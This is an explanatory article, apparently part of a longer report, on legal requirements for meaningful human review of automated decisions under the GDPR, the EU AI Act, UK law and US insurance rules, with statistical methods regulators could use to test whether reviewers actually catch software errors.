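Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a social benefit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: a contract makes the automated decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

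Article 22 stops applying once a person is genuinely involved, so its reach depends on what that person has to do. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that "a token review" is not enough. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even if a person at the lender formally makes the decision. The case concerned credit, but the same reasoning might apply to a forecast of the length of a patient's stay if staff relied on it heavily.

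Two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about the same review process. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said software detected suspicious activity, a specialist team investigated, and two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

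In April 2023, the appeal court disagreed about three of the four drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown its employees' work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how the employees influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible (BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* compares the four cases). The district court had accepted a description of the procedure, but the appeal court looked at what happened in each case, so a written policy requiring two reviewers would not meet its standard.

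Uber had also argued that explaining its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets, but the appeal court held that this did not justify withholding all information from the three drivers. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the ruling (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

Data protection authorities can also enforce Article 22, with much larger penalties. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, cites a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or removed drivers for low ratings. Uber replied that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief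 and that it had never automated permanent removals, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million*. Uber has appealed, and there was no final court decision as of October, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes as high-risk any AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

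Article 14 therefore concerns whether people *can* intervene. It doesn't generally require anyone to examine each case, and a well-designed override button is not evidence that anyone used it. The Act also doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it probably wouldn't apply to a scheme like Robodebt.

The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in June. The new date for systems of this kind is 2 December 2027, and the oversight requirement itself has not changed (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). National market surveillance authorities will then enforce it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the delay only bought time. If an AI system ends someone's benefits before December 2027, Article 22 is the more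 useful protection.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. It defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make significant decisions this way, but they must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health information, so many insurance and disability cases remain restricted.

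The Act does not define meaningful involvement, although ministers can do so by regulation. The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, understand the system, and consider the relevant facts before the decision takes effect. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved, and a regulator could ask for that record and compare it with the computer logs.

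The draft may leave a gap for simple rules. Under the draft, software that only applies a rule already set by a person, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards, is not making a decision of its own. An agency could argue that income averaging is also just a rule. The draft does count an automated assessment of benefit entitlement as a decision, but its example involves profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone.

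The Act applies a much weaker test to the intelligence services. For them, a decision is not entirely automated if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it. Nobody has to take that opportunity, so even nominal review might pass.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

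| Rule | What it requires of the human | Main enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | A qualified reviewer, and a decision based on the patient's own circumstances | CMS |
| ERISA | "Full and fair" review, not yet defined for AI | Labor Department and courts |
| California's SB 1120 | A qualified professional who considers the patient's history and the doctor's recommendation | Two state agencies |
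| GDPR Article 22 | More than a token review. The Amsterdam appeal court looked for evidence in each case | Data protection authorities and courts |
| AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 | A trained person able to understand and override the system | National market surveillance authorities |
| UK 2025 Act | Meaningful involvement, or safeguards if there is none. Draft guidance also asks for records | ICO and courts |

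Signing a decision without reviewing it would probably fail most of these tests, as it did under the plan terms in the Cigna case, where the judge rejected review in which a doctor merely "pushes the button". But a regulator first has to detect that this happened, and none of these rules sets a measurable standard for doing so.

### Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

A low override rate becomes informative once a regulator knows roughly how often the software is wrong. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations, 10% of them are wrong, and reviewers change 0.5%:

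- Wrong recommendations: 10% × 1,000 = 100
- Recommendations changed: 0.5% × 1,000 = 5
- Highest possible catch rate: 5 ÷ 100 = 5%

The reviewers caught fewer than 5% of the errors if any of their five changes was to a correct recommendation.

The organisation's logs should contain the override rate. To estimate the error rate, independent experts would have to check a random sample of the recommendations. If they checked 200 and found 20 wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 6.6% and 14.9% (with 95% confidence). Even if the rate were only 6.6%, reviewers who changed 0.5% of recommendations would have caught at most 7.6% of the errors.

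A regulator can also measure the catch rate directly by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones, as the EDPS suggested in its checklist. If 60 planted errors all get through, the catch rate is probably below about 5%. This is because reviewers who caught 5% of such errors would miss all 60 only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). For *n* planted errors with none caught, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

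| Planted errors, none caught | Catch rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ten planted errors are therefore too few to show that review is nominal. The calculation also assumes that reviewers' chances of catching each error are independent. If all 60 go to the same doctor, the result is weak evidence about that doctor's colleagues.

The planted cases have to look real and be about as hard to spot as genuine mistakes. The regulator must also remove them before anyone sends out a decision. Made-up files would avoid any risk to a real patient, though experienced reviewers might recognise them.

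Planting both wrong approvals and wrong denials would let a regulator distinguish automation bias from financial incentives. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 60 wrong approvals but only 3 of 60 wrong denials. Chance would almost never produce such a large difference. If the two sets of errors were equally easy to spot, the regulator should look at how managers reward and instruct the reviewers.

### Review time

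Time records can disprove review more easily than they can prove it. A doctor who signs 400 denials in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, which is too little to read a nursing record. But half an hour logged on a file does not prove that the doctor read it.

An average review time can hide cases that nobody reviewed. If a reviewer signs 90 cases in one second each and spends ten minutes on each of another ten, the average is 61 seconds, even though 90% of the people got no review. A regulator should therefore ask for the time spent on every case and a log of which documents the reviewer opened and when. If a decision depends on clinical notes, a log showing that nobody opened them is better evidence of a missing review than any average. Such a log would also fit the Medicare Advantage and California rules, which specify the information a decision must take into account.

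### Blind re-review of random samples

In a blind re-review, independent experts decide a random sample of cases again without knowing what the software recommended or what the first reviewer decided. The sample should include both approvals and denials so that the experts can't guess the original decision.

Precise results need large samples. A simple random sample of 250 denials, the size of the inspector general's, would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take about 1,000 denials. A regulator that wanted separate figures for each insurer and each type of care would need a sample of that size for every combination, which soon becomes expensive.

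Some disagreement is unavoidable. If two independent doctors disagree with each other in 8% of cases and with the insurer in 10%, the insurer's reviewers may be no worse than the independent doctors. The direction of disagreement could be more revealing. Honest differences of opinion should include some cases in which the insurer paid for care the independent doctors would have denied. If almost all the disagreements are about care the insurer refused, the insurer is probably applying a stricter standard than the doctors.

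Re-review measures the quality of the final decisions, so it cannot show on its own what the human reviewer contributed. If the software were very accurate, the decisions would score well even if the reviewer did nothing. Comparing the software's recommendations with the final decisions on the same sample would show whether the reviewer improved on the recommendations.

### Differences between reviewers

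If an organisation assigns cases roughly at random, every reviewer gets a similar mix, so large differences in their override rates must come from the reviewers. Suppose 20 reviewers each handle 1,000 cases and override 5% on average. If their rates differed only by chance, nearly all would fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. A reviewer who overrode 0.1% would almost certainly be working differently from the rest.

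That reviewer may not be the worst one, because the others may be overriding good recommendations, as Sweden's employment caseworkers often did. The regulator would therefore have to re-review a sample of each reviewer's cases. This comparison also can't detect a problem that all the reviewers share, since 20 reviewers who change almost nothing would look consistent.

### Publishing the results

Insurers and agencies could publish override and overturn rates every year for each type of decision. They would have to count denials changed to approvals separately from approvals changed to denials, because otherwise a payer could report a high override rate that consisted mostly of reviewers refusing claims the software would have paid. They would also have to publish the appeal rate alongside the overturn rate. Utah's and Washington's laws will produce some of these figures, though neither appears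 to require override rates or independent re-review.

### How these tests can mislead

Override rates are more useful for deciding when to investigate than as targets, because a target would be easy to meet and could make decisions worse. Suppose a regulator requires reviewers to change 5% of recommendations, but the software is wrong in only 1% of cases. In 1,000 cases, reviewers would have to make 50 changes, at least 40 of them to correct recommendations. They could meet the target by changing trivial cases, or ones in which the claimant was unlikely to complain.

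Organisations can manipulate the other measures too. Staff can leave a file open while they do something else, warn each other about planted cases, or work more carefully when they know an audit is under way. A regulator can reduce these problems by taking logs directly from the system and examining past periods chosen without notice. Using several tests together also helps, because faking consistent time records, document logs and re-review results is much harder than faking one figure.

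Quick agreement is often reasonable. Someone can confirm in seconds that a hospital has billed twice for the same scan. If software is wrong on average once in 1,000 recommendations, a perfect reviewer would change nothing in about 37% of batches of 1,000. Regulators should set the expected review time and catch rate for each type of decision after watching careful reviewers work on similar cases.

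### Letting software approve but never deny

Testing human review is expensive, and experiments suggest that even attentive reviewers miss many errors. Another safeguard might therefore protect people better than having a person check every case.

Some insurers already let software approve requests and leave the rest to a person. Reviewers with 100 hours for 1,000 requests can spend six minutes on each, but if software approves 800, they can spend 30 minutes on each of the remaining 200. The insurer has to accept some wrong approvals, but it can check a sample of the software's approvals afterwards.

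The payer may use the time saved to employ fewer reviewers, and those reviewers may expect to deny any case the software did not approve. The approach also helps less when a system exists only to find debts. An agency could let software close investigations, but people would still have to establish every debt, and Robodebt's planners had counted on avoiding that work.

### Automatic appeals and penalties

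Under automatic appeals, an independent reviewer would examine every denial without the patient having to ask, so people too ill or discouraged to appeal would get the same protection as everyone else. Medicare Advantage already sends denials to an independent reviewer automatically when the insurer upholds them on a first appeal.

Extending this to all prior authorization denials would be a large but manageable task. At half an hour each, reviewing the 4.1 million denials from 2024 would take about 2 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,000 full-time reviewers. That is about eight times the number of medical directors at naviHealth alone. A regulator could start with denials that would interrupt care or cost a patient more than a set amount. Independent reviewers with too many cases could also start signing without reading, so they would need the same tests as the insurer's own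 staff.

Automatic appeals would not necessarily make insurers more careful. In the earlier model, a wrong denial saves the insurer $10,000, a reversal costs it an extra $500, and 80% of appeals succeed. Even if every denial went to appeal, a wrong one would cost the insurer an expected 0.8 × $10,500 = $8,400, which is less than the $10,000 cost of approving the request.

A penalty for each reversed denial could change this. If *F* is the penalty, and the model's other symbols keep their meanings, a wrong denial stops being profitable when:

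*a·r*·(*V* + *h* + *F*) > *V*

*F* would have to exceed about $93,700 if 12% of wrong denials were appealed, but only $2,000 if every denial were. The two measures therefore work much better together than separately, because the fine can be much smaller if it nearly always applies.

A fine for each reversed denial would give insurers a reason to fight the many appeals they now concede quickly. It would also punish an insurer that denied an incomplete request and correctly approved it when the missing records arrived. Regulators could exempt those cases, or base the penalty on the error rate in a blind re-review, which an insurer can't reduce by discouraging appeals. Large penalties might also lead insurers to cover useless treatment rather than risk a fine, and members would eventually pay some of the cost.

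### Proof that the system works before use

The law could also require organisations to prove that a system works before they use it on anyone. KFF reports a proposal that the US Food and Drug Administration assess insurers' coverage algorithms before use, as it does with AI in medical devices. A trial could run the software on past cases with known answers, or alongside normal decisions without affecting them. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the software would have to get about 300 randomly chosen cases right with no mistakes.

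This would suit systems that apply one rule to everyone. Australian officials' own test in 2014 showed that averaging income rarely gave the right debt. A duty to submit that result to an independent body with power to refuse approval would probably have stopped Robodebt before any letters were sent.

Medical decisions are harder to test in advance because doctors may disagree about the right answer. Testing the software alone would also miss much of what the plaintiffs allege about nH Predict, because managers could turn a forecast that passed an accuracy test into a target for ending care. The trial would have to include the reviewers, working at their normal speed and under their usual performance targets, and measure how many wrong recommendations they stopped.

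An approval can also become outdated when the software, the rules or the applicants change. SB 1120 requires health plans to review their tools' performance periodically and revise the tools to maximise accuracy. An approval system would need a similar duty, with a new trial whenever an organisation changed the model, cut the time allowed for review or began judging reviewers by how often they agreed with the model.
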